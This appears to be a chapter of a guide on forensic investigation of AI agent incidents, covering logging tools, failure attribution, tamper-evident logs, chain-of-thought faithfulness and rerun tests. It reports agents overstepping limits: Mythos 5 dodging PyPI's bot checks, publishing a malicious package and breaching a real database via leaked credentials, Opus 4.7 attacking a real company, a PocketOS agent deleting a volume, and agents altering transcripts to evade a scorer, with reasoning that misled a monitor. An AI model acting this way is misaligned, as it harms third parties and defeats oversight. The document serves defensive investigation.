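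Problems that develop over several steps are particularly hard for automated review to catch. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an AI judge with human reviewers on conversations with a Singapore coffee chain's ordering agent. In one batch, the AI judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that people had found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects. It did better with faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than with faults it could detect only by keeping track of the customer's basket.

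The judge had recorded many of the defects. Across 220 conversations it wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or baskets, but its form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The software that decided whether a conversation passed never used those scores. An investigator can avoid this by giving the AI reviewer a category for anything else that looks wrong and making sure a person reads those notes.

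To estimate how much a review has missed, a person can read a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewing AI passed as clean. If a sample of 300 contains no problems, the true rate of missed cases is probably below 1%, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size to get a 95% upper limit. Among 100,000 transcripts, that still allows for up to 1,000 missed cases. Random sampling is poor at finding rare events, so the investigator should also read more of the risky runs, such as those with large payments or deleted files.

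If people have measured what share of real cases the AI catches, they can correct its count. Suppose it raises no false alarms and catches 22% of real cases, as in Zhang and colleagues' first batch (two of nine). Twenty flagged cases would then suggest about 90 real ones. But with a sample of only nine, the 95% range for the catch rate runs from 6% to 55%, so the true number could be from about 36 to more than 300. If the AI flags nothing, this correction doesn't help, because zero divided by any catch rate is still zero.

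Investigators also need to check how complete their set of transcripts is, and METR's check is a good model. Its team picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. An early version of this test suggested that the first 285 or so transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30% in a larger test. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which METR already had. In the larger set, METR's AI reviewers found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages and the likely author of six more. METR learned of the altered transcripts only from this larger set.

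## Forensic tools for agent records

Software can do part of this work, but it is more reliable for some tasks than others. Programs that record an agent while it runs are fairly mature. Programs that collect its files after an incident are new and seem to have few users. Programs for identifying the step where a run went wrong are still incorrect in roughly half to three-quarters of real failures.

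### Logging before an incident

A tracing product stores a run as a tree of spans. Each span is a timestamped record of one operation, such as a model or tool call, with a reference to the operation that started it. LangSmith is a well-known commercial product, and Langfuse and Arize Phoenix are open-source alternatives. The developer adds a few lines of code around each function worth recording, and the product collects the spans. Work outside those functions leaves no span, so a background script like the one METR traced could run for hours without appearing in the trace.

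Many such products take their field names from OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the basic record as a span for one call to a model. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists what later versions added, including tool definitions and call details in version 1.38 and document retrieval in 1.40. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends that products built on version 1.36 or earlier keep producing the old fields by default. One "OpenTelemetry-compatible" log may therefore contain tool definitions while another does not. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official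 release there by 21 August.

The biggest gap in agent records is the text of prompts and responses. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, points out that debugging a bad answer usually requires this text, but standard conventions exclude it by default because it is sensitive. A company may therefore have the time, duration and cost of every model call but none of the text the model received.

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured how gaps in an agent's logs affect the search for an error's origin. They generated 312 runs in which an agent had to update one record. In 216 runs, they planted a reference to the wrong record at a chosen step, and the error surfaced only in a final check. Five language models then read the logs and tried to name the step where the error began. With full logs, they succeeded in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. With only the fields that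 Zhu and Pu matched to OpenTelemetry's conventions, the models still recognised almost every failed run, but none found the right step more than 0.5% of the time. The faults were artificial. The set of fields was also minimal, so a company that records prompts and results should do better. The content of the agent's decisions mattered most. Every model scored zero without it, even with all the other fields.

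Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs that went wrong at different steps but left identical logs. It was impossible to tell from such a log which step was at fault, yet two of the five models named a single step every time, even when instructed to check that the evidence was sufficient.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, compares 16 research methods for logging agents. Most record individual model and tool calls, but fewer record exchanges between agents, the reasoning behind an action, or the permissions that allowed it. Crane and Railway later disputed the permissions in the PocketOS run, and an ordinary trace of that run would have shown the deletion request but not what else the token could do. The survey doesn't compare commercial products, some of which may record more.

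Wang and colleagues also found that most methods build logging into the agent's own software, and few monitor the agent from outside. AgentSight, one of the exceptions, observes encrypted connections and operating-system activity on the agent's machine. It can record effects that the agent's software never logged, but someone has to work out which task each effect belongs to. A company with a powerful agent would benefit from keeping both kinds of log.

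Audit logs from cloud, office-software and model vendors mainly show who used a service and when. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, records calls to models on its Bedrock service, but the customer has to switch on a separate log to keep the prompts and answers. Microsoft's Purview audit log lists the files Copilot used in a conversation but leaves out the text. OpenAI's audit log for API customers covers administrators' actions, such as creating a key. These logs are good evidence because the agent normally can't edit them, but they are not always complete. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that could leave a file out of Copilot's audit record when a user asked for a summary that didn't link to the file.

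### Collecting records after an incident

*AgentDFIR* is a free program that copies the files left on a computer by Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents, and builds a timeline from them. It labels an action "reported" if the only evidence is the model's statement that it ran a command, "observed" if the transcript contains a tool call, and "corroborated" if an independent record, such as the operating system's log, has a matching entry. These labels fit the method of starting from the affected systems, because they help keep investigators from treating an agent's own account as proof. The label "contradicted" needs more careful interpretation, since a missing entry in the system log may just mean that nobody had switched on that kind of logging.

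The program also takes sensible precautions against hostile evidence. It never runs the suspect software, records every file it fails to copy, and neutralises hidden characters that could mislead the analyst. It works mainly from files, so it won't recover a conversation that existed only in memory. It had six stars on GitHub in September 2026 (users star a project to bookmark or endorse it), which suggests very few users. Its maker cites no independent test.

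*AgentTrace* combines existing logs from seven kinds of source, including OpenTelemetry spans, login records and network traffic, and looks for six attack patterns, such as prompt injection and stolen credentials. It uses fixed rules and no AI, so an analyst can check why it flagged something. Its rules cover only attacks, so it would probably miss the refund agent's double payments. The program has had one release, version 0.1.0, and its maker has tested it only on invented data.

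The two programs are easy to confuse because AgentTrace's package on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, is named "agentdfir". An unrelated research system for logging agents is also called AgentTrace. The case file should therefore record the exact program, its version and its hash.

The tool that Gruber and Hilgert released with their OpenClaw study has a better scientific basis, because their experiments established which actions change which files. It flags deleted or altered records and lets an examiner browse sessions. File locations and configuration stayed the same across their repeated runs, even when the agent's choices varied, so a program can find the files reliably. However, the tool covers only OpenClaw, and a new version of the agent could move the files.

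For other agents, investigators can check forensic software against a written guide. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03* describes where Claude Code stores its records on Windows. The file history.jsonl contains only the user's prompts, while the agent's answers and tool calls are in separate files under the projects folder. If the software's output seems incomplete, an investigator can look in those files.

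Before using any of these programs on real evidence, the investigator should test it on a known case. The investigator can install the same version of the agent on a spare machine, have it perform ten recorded actions, delete one session, and see what the program recovers. This takes an afternoon, and the investigator can also cite the result if an opponent later questions the program.

Debugging tools such as *agent-xray* can also help. It reconstructs what was in the model's context at each step, as far as the logs allow. It also grades runs from "broken" to "golden", but the grades measure whether a run was orderly, and the tool's maker warns that a golden run can have the wrong answer. The refund agent might have scored well, since only 14 of its 412 payment requests returned an error.

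### Naming the step that went wrong

In failure attribution, a program reads the log of a failed run and tries to identify the step that decided the outcome and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. Researchers usually define that step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The 2025 benchmark Who&When tested this on 184 failures, and the best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models scored 11% on TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark for diagnosing runs.

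Newer methods examine how an error spreads. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark suspicious steps, and assess whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, a second agent overlooked one film when comparing two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave a count of five instead of six. The method identified step 16 as the source of the error, because the table was correct and the final count only repeated the mistake.

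*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler program that learns from labelled failures which words and fragments of text tend to appear in the decisive step. The program was tested on real failures and on Who&When Pro, a set of planted ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), each planted failure was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and was kept only if the run then failed. This method makes the correct answers reliable, but it also makes the task easier.

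*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats missing information as the main problem. The researchers built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 real failures with the full input to each step, and tested how much accuracy dropped without those inputs.

| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of 2025 | 184 real (Who&When) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
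| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 planted (Who&When Pro) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 planted (Who&When Pro) | – | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 real (TraceElephant) | – | 27.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 220 real (TraceElephant) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, without inputs and run details | The same 220 | 54% | 17% |

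Forensic tools have improved since 2025, and better models don't explain all of the improvement. Deng and colleagues reran the simplest 2025 method, which shows a model the whole log at once, with three 2026 models. It still found the right step in at most 17.9% of cases.

Scores on planted errors are weak evidence of how well a tool would work in a real incident. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.75% of the planted errors after they removed the task description and masked the content words, so it may be detecting the form of the planted text more than the mistake. It also did badly on agent software it had not seen in training, where it found the right step in 49.03% of all runs combined, slightly less often than always choosing the last step would (49.38%). The program would usually not have seen a company's own agent in training either.

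Even experts disagree about which step was decisive. Those who labelled TraceElephant first worked independently, and their agreement on the step was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Definitions of the decisive step also vary. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until then. An investigator using the "earliest error" definition would blame the agent that invented the fact. A report that names a decisive step should therefore state which definition it uses.

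None of these results would support a finding about a single incident. Even the best-scoring method picks the wrong step in nearly half of real failures, and its output doesn't reliably show which ones. The methods also have to choose a step in the log, so they can't identify causes such as an employee typing the wrong refund limit into a document or PocketOS leaving a powerful token in a readable file. These are often the causes a company can fix.

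These tools can still help an investigator decide what to read first. In a test on 126 real failures, the right step was among the three that Duan and colleagues' program ranked highest 77.78% of the time. However, the runs averaged only about nine steps, so three steps were about a third of the log, and picking three at random would have succeeded 34.6% of the time. Finding the right step is much harder in an incident log with thousands of steps.

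### Looking for patterns across many runs

Insights Generator, a system developed at Scale AI, looks for behaviour that recurs across many runs. An orchestrator agent receives a question such as "why do these runs fail?" and sends "scouts" to read a sample of the runs and suggest hypotheses. An "investigator" agent then takes one hypothesis, checks every run for the behaviour it describes, and compares groups of runs, such as successful and failed ones. It labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The final report gives how many runs show each confirmed pattern and cites examples.

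In one set of exam questions, for example, the system reported that 94 of 112 wrong answers produced with Python came from code that ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model. When human experts used the system's reports to improve the code and instructions around an agent, the agent's score rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points with the best competing reports.

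This is good evidence that the reports are useful, but a useful report can still contain false findings. An AI does much of the classification behind the counts, so a person should check a sample. A pattern also shows only that two things occur together. Manglik and colleagues designed the system for large collections of runs, and in a single incident it is most useful for context. For the refund agent, it could count how often, after earlier timeouts, the agent requested a second payment without checking the order. If the agent nearly always did this, the company would know that the double payments came from its usual behavior and not from bad luck that night.

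### Tamper-evident logs

A hash shows whether a file has changed since somebody copied it. A hash chain extends this check to a growing log by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, but real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:40, read refund limit of $5,000 | None | 7c1e |
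| 2 | 21:52, paid refund of $1,200 | 7c1e | b90a |
| 3 | 22:05, closed the request | b90a | 4d27 |

If someone later changes the refund in entry 2 to $200, the entry's hash also changes, say to e613. Entry 3 still contains b90a, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will notice the mismatch. The forger can put e613 into entry 3 as well, but then entry 3's hash is no longer 4d27, and an outsider who received 4d27 that night can detect the forgery. If nobody received it, the forger can recalculate the whole chain and leave no mismatch. Deleting entry 3 would also leave a valid chain of two entries. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a place that neither the agent nor its administrators can alter.

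The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent paid $1,200 and its software logged $200, the chain would protect the wrong figure. It also wouldn't reveal a payment that the software never logged, so an investigator has to compare the log with the payment service's ledger. The sealed evidence packages that AgentDFIR produces have the same limits, because they protect records only from the moment of collection.

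*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format built on such a chain. Each entry must state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. This matters when a company claims that it had a safeguard, because an entry written afterwards can't prove that a check took place first. The software must record a refusal before the action would have run. The format also has a field for the program that wrote the entry, if that was not the agent, and an optional timestamp from an outside authority. To protect privacy, it stores hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. Nobody can recover a prompt from its hash, so a company that adopted the format would have to keep the prompts elsewhere for an investigation.

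The proposal is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and is not a standard. The second version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless somebody renews or replaces it. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's logging duties, although the EU has postponed them.

Sharif also matches the format to several security and AI standards, some of them still drafts. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, in 2025. Another is the European standard prEN 18229-1, where "pr" marks a draft. Drafts can change considerably before publication, so if a vendor says that its logs comply with one, the investigator should ask which version it means and who checked.

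## What the agent's chain of thought and later answers can show

Investigators can establish from an agent's logs that it deleted a volume, but they can rarely tell from the logs why. The chain of thought often seems to give the reason, because the model writes it in ordinary English just before acting. In July 2026 Anthropic relied on chains of thought to explain why its models had attacked real companies, and in September it withdrew part of the explanation. The chain of thought is still worth having, but many investigators will get only a shortened version or none.

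### What the vendors return

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the full chain of thought of the models they host. A customer can get a reasoning summary, a shortened rewrite of the original. The customer's software often also receives an encrypted copy, which it can't read but sends back with the next request. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Google's *Gemini thinking*, as they stood in late 2026.

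| Model | Default | If the developer switches summaries on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most recent models | Encrypted copy, no readable text | Summary and encrypted copy |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | Summary and encrypted copy, if the model's thinking is on | The same |
| OpenAI | No readable text; an encrypted copy if OpenAI isn't storing the response | Summary as well |
| Google | Final output and an encrypted signature | Summary as well, though it may be empty |
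| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | Full text, if the operator's software saves it | Not needed |

The developer has to choose the setting before the run. McCanna looked for the model's reasoning in his Claude Code session logs and found a 600-character signature but no text. He writes that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. Anthropic's documentation describes no setting that returns it, so a large customer should check its contract. Open-weight models are the main exception. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its reasoning.

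The model may have reasoned before acting even if the reasoning summary is empty. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a participant reproduced a fault that left summaries empty on three GPT-5 models even when the developer had asked for them. The bill can help because vendors charge for the hidden text. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens (fragments of text) each response used. An investigator may therefore be able to show that the model wrote several thousand tokens before a deletion, even though nobody at the company can read them.

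PocketOS's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. If Cursor had turned on the model's thinking, it would by default have received a summary of what the model wrote before the deletion. Crane could have asked Cursor for that summary, which would have been more useful than the explanation he got afterwards.

Summaries of a model's reasoning are written by a different model and leave out a great deal. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary covered only the closing remarks on formatting. A summary can easily omit a doubt that the model expressed in one sentence, so the absence of doubt in a summary is very weak evidence that the model had none.

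Some of Anthropic's newer models also write progress updates, short notes for the person watching the agent. With summaries switched on, these look the same as summarised reasoning, so an investigator could mistake a message to the user for the model's private reasoning. Reviewers should get the prompt along with any summary. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues, who found that summaries and full reasoning varied in how much they helped readers predict whether an answer was correct, depending on whether the reader could see the prompt and how capable the reader was.

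### Information, plans and reasons

An investigator can use reasoning text as evidence of what information the model had noted, what it planned to do, or why it acted. The evidence gets weaker in that order.

The information an agent mentions is the easiest thing to check. If the refund agent wrote "the limit is $5,000" before paying $1,200, the investigator can find the policy document in the transcript and confirm that the figure came from there. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent noted that the package server's cache contained paths fetched by other users. This helps explain how agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate discovered one another, and the server's records can confirm that the paths were there. If an agent doesn't mention a fact, the investigator can't safely conclude that it didn't know it, because a model can read something and act on it without saying so.

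A plan in an agent's chain of thought shows only what the agent intended, so investigators also need evidence of what it did next. METR quotes an agent called PHASEONE[big] reasoning that it should find ways to delegate work and not own everything itself. METR also estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board during its active periods, and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, so METR paraphrased the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

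Reasons and beliefs are much harder to establish, because a model can choose an action first and write a justification for it afterwards. An agent's conduct can still be evidence of a belief if it would make little sense without that belief. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents altered their transcripts and sometimes warned new arrivals not to look at the answer, in case the automated scorer disqualified them for having seen it. It is hard to see why they would have done either unless they expected, mistakenly, that the scorer would check. An investigator should look for conduct of this kind before writing that an agent believed something.

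### How faithful the text is

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reports what led the model to act. To measure faithfulness, researchers usually ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

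Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in 2025, and the models revealed their use of the hint in only 1% to 20% of cases, as summarised in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning of open-weight models with the answers that users see. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint, the visible answer did not. For two models, including gpt-oss-120b, this happened more than 90% of the time. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. A company that has only the agent's messages to the user is therefore missing much of what is in the reasoning, but even both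 together would leave gaps.

These figures vary too much for an investigator to apply one of them to a particular agent, and developers' published tests aren't a good substitute. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include results in its safety reports.

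A statement's position in the chain of thought may matter too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes experiments in which researchers corrupted individual steps of a model's reasoning to see whether the answer changed. Corrupting steps beyond roughly 70% to 85% of the way through had no effect on the answer. The model may therefore have already settled on an action before it writes the sentences just before that action, which is where a reader would naturally look for the reason.

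Written reasoning is probably more informative on long tasks than the hint tests suggest. A model can follow a hint to a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down, but it can't easily break into a server over several hours without using text to work out and keep track of intermediate steps. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and found that models generally revealed what they were doing when the hidden task was hard enough to require written reasoning. Work by Yueh-Han and colleagues also suggests that models have difficulty controlling what they write in their chain of thought, which makes deliberate concealment harder.

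This argument is stronger for methods than for motives. An agent that tries twenty email providers has to keep track of which ones failed, but it doesn't need an accurate account of why it is still trying. So even on a long task, the chain of thought may reliably show how the agent did something but be a poor guide to why it thought this was acceptable. The Mythos 5 incident fits this pattern well.

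### The Mythos 5 incident

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text. The target company was fictional. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents specified which systems were off limits.

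The run lasted 1,881 actions, and the model reached the real internet at about action 30. It then read in a document that a user at the fictional company would periodically install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the user to install it.

At action 81 the agent ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not okay. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, but its reasons were poor. It didn't recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the systems' date, in 2026, as a sign of staging.

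The model spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for free numbers and then for cryptocurrency to buy one. It found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and published the package at around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. When these scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the live database of the company that ran it. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

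In its account of 30 July, Anthropic repeatedly described what Claude "believed", including that the package registry was part of the simulation. Its main evidence for that belief was that the model had written it down. Anthropic criticised the lengths to which the model went, but judged the three incidents it had found "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model (the harness is the software around the model).

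In September Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said it wrote the July account that way because it wanted to disclose quickly. The fuller investigation found recklessness and what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool output without the rest of the transcript and were asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated the output as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions and did not address the question for 27%.

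So the model could recognise the signs, but the earlier part of the run changed how it interpreted them. The comparison doesn't show that it was lying. The original model had read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which is a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, and the fresh copies had not. Anthropic had also asked the copies a direct question, while the original was working on a task. Anthropic doesn't report how often the copies would mistake simulated output for real output, which would help in interpreting their answers.

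Other evidence counts against the July account. The model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Five times, it responded to signs that the internet was real by writing that its next step would work either way, though never while considering a harmful action. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with stronger signs, the model acknowledged them more often but mostly carried on. Interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity, gave weak evidence of doubts it did not express.

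Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite having strong evidence that they were real, and there is reason to doubt that this stated belief was what made it go ahead. Whether it actually believed it was in a simulation remains an open question, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed at times about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

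The model's reasoning misled the monitor, which flagged about 50% of the actions when it didn't read the reasoning and only about 1% when it did. The reasoning could also mislead a human reader, so it is safer to study the actions before reading it.

### Why a later answer is not a recollection

A model asked about an incident writes a new answer from the record it receives, as the PocketOS agent did when Crane questioned it. That record may not include the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI models older than GPT-5.6 don't receive reasoning from earlier turns by default, and Anthropic also drops it for some older models. Without that reasoning, the model has to explain its behaviour from its actions and messages, much as an outsider would.

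Outside consultants may question the agent without its earlier reasoning and not notice. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on four recent models, only the account that created the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. If the transcript comes from any other account, Anthropic's system removes the reasoning and the model answers without it, with no error message. OpenAI also removes reasoning when the organisation changes and, from GPT-6.2, when somebody has edited earlier content, but its response includes a field that gives the reason. The investigator should question the agent from the company's own account and check whether any reasoning was missing.

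Models will also confess to things they didn't do. Anthropic gave nine models the transcripts of three of its incidents and asked whether the reasoning in them was biased. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 admitted bias in nearly every answer, although other models had written all three transcripts. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own transcript. The confessions by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were reasonable assessments of the transcripts and closer to the truth than Mythos 5's denials, but they couldn't have come from memory.

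### How the question changes the answer

To find out how Mythos 5 would have answered during its run, Anthropic cut off the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human and collected the replies. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. The rate had fallen to around 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. After the software compacted the transcript for the second time, the rate jumped to about 40% and then settled at around 30%. Asking only at the end would therefore have given an investigator a very different impression from asking at action 70.

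The wording of the question also mattered. Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, an effect Anthropic describes as not large. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. That may be right, but the model may also have taken the promise of privacy as a sign that the questioner expected a confession, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

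Pressing for an explanation didn't reliably make the answers more accurate. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1% or 2%.

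In a separate incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When asked afterwards whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that it had no permission. An investigator could conclude from the first answer alone that the model thought it had permission, or from the second alone that it knew it had none. The model's reasoning during the run supports neither conclusion well, because it had hardly considered whether it had permission.

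Riper (2026), in *Agentic AI as Evidence*, gives sensible advice from a forensic investigator's perspective. He accepts that one can interview an agent, but would use the answers to find logs, prompts and approvals, and would corroborate whatever the agent claims. In practice, an investigator can do this as follows:

1. Question a copy of the session, and save every question and answer.
2. Ask at several points, including just before the harmful action. Cutting off the end of a transcript leaves the earlier text unchanged, so it shouldn't cause the vendor to drop the reasoning.
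3. Begin with open questions, such as "What is this system?", and only then ask about permission or harm.
4. Repeat each question many times with different wording, and report the range of answers.
5. Ask where a fact came from, then look it up. "Which tool result told you that this volume belonged to staging?" is more useful than "Why did you delete it?"
6. Put the same questions to a different model with the same record. If it confesses just as readily, the original agent's confession adds nothing to the record.

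Asking an agent to print its hidden reasoning is unlikely to help. Several of Anthropic's recent models may refuse, and anything a model prints could be newly written rather than a copy of its original reasoning.

### The PocketOS apology

Crane's agent told him that it had guessed, and it listed the rules it said it had broken. The list may well be accurate, because the model probably had both the rules and a record of its actions in its context and could compare them. A person with the transcript could and should make the same comparison.

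The agent's later answer can't establish that a guess caused the deletion. If the transcript shows that the agent never looked up which environments used the volume before deleting it, the investigator can report that it didn't check, but not why. The model may have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, overlooked the question, or noted the risk and gone ahead. The reasoning from before the deletion, if Cursor has any, would be better evidence of which happened, though still not proof.

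Crane also asked his question after the damage was obvious, and he worded it as if the agent had done wrong. Models often agree with an accusation, as Opus 4.7 did. If he had asked whether the deletion was within the agent's instructions, the agent might have confidently defended it. An apology is also weak evidence of what the agent will do next time, since a new session normally starts without the conversation in which the model apologised.

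### Working rules for the report

Investigators can tell from the reasoning text alone what the model wrote and when. With the transcript, they can usually tell which facts the model had noted. Conclusions about the model's plans, reasons and beliefs need support from its conduct, and conclusions about causes often need reruns as well.

| What the investigator wants to state | Evidence needed | Suitable wording |
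|---|---|---|
| The model had noted a fact | Reasoning text, checked against what the model had received | "Before action 82, the model wrote that PyPI's sign-up page resembled the real internet." |
| It followed a plan | Reasoning text and later actions that match | "The model wrote that it would publish a package under this name, and later did so." |
| It held a belief | Conduct that would make little sense without the belief | "The model repeatedly described the systems as simulated. The evidence does not establish that this is why it continued." |
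| It acted for a particular reason | Conduct and, where possible, reruns with that reason removed | "The model gave the credential error as its reason. We have not tested this." |
| It never considered the risk | Rarely provable; silence is weak evidence even in the full text | "The summary contains no mention of backups. We did not have the full reasoning." |
| It admitted fault | The exact question, its timing and the other answers | "Asked after the deletion why it had acted, the model answered that it had guessed." |

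Investigators should state in the report whether they read the full chain of thought, a summary or only the agent's messages. They should use "knew", "intended" and "lied" only when they have evidence beyond the model's own words. They should be just as careful with "believed", even when it favours the agent, because Anthropic's mistake in July was to accept an innocent explanation too readily.

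## Testing an explanation by rerunning the agent

An investigator who thinks that a document, an instruction or an error message led an agent to do harm can change that one item, run the agent again and see whether it still acts the same way. Researchers call this resampling when they restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, usually many times. Rerunning the agent tests an explanation without relying on the model's account of itself. But it is easy to do badly, and even a good result describes what the agent tends to do, which is not quite the same as what it did during the incident.

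### The five steps

1. Restore the exact context. This includes the model version and settings, the system prompt, the tool definitions, every earlier message and result, and any compaction summary.
2. Choose the decision point. The cut should come before the model begins to consider the harmful action. If the remaining text already contains "I'll pay this now", a change elsewhere will have little chance to matter.
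3. Change one thing, such as a figure in a document, and leave everything else alone.
4. Run both versions many times with simulated tools. A program or another model makes up the tool results, so that nothing reaches a real system. With live tools, a refund agent would pay the customers again.
5. Compare how often the agent takes the harmful action in each version. An ordinary program can usually count this from the tool calls.

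The investigator should decide the number of reruns in advance, because it is tempting to stop once the results look favourable. The unedited version should reproduce the original behaviour reasonably often. If it rarely does, either part of the context is missing or the original run was unusual, and the investigator should find out which.

### The refund agent

At 21:52 the retailer's agent paid a $1,200 refund, twelve minutes after reading a policy document that gave the refund limit as $5,000 instead of $500. The investigator cuts the transcript where the $1,200 request arrives and checks that no earlier message repeats the wrong limit. The investigator then reruns the agent from that point, using the faulty document in half of the runs and correcting the limit in the rest.

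| Policy document | Reruns | Refund paid | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty ($5,000) | 50 | 44 | 88% | About 76% to 94% |
| Correct ($500) | 50 | 3 | 6% | About 2% to 16% |

The true rate is the share of reruns in which the agent would pay if the investigator could keep rerunning it forever. A 95% interval is a range calculated with a formula, here Wilson's, that produces ranges containing the true rate about 95% of the time. These two intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With only ten reruns, nine payments would have given an interval of about 60% to 98%.

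Suppose instead that none of the 50 reruns with the correct document had paid. The retailer still could not conclude that the agent is now safe. If the true rate of wrong payments were 6%, the chance of seeing none in 50 reruns would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%, which is unlikely but possible. At that rate, an agent that handles twenty oversized requests a night would wrongly pay about one of them.

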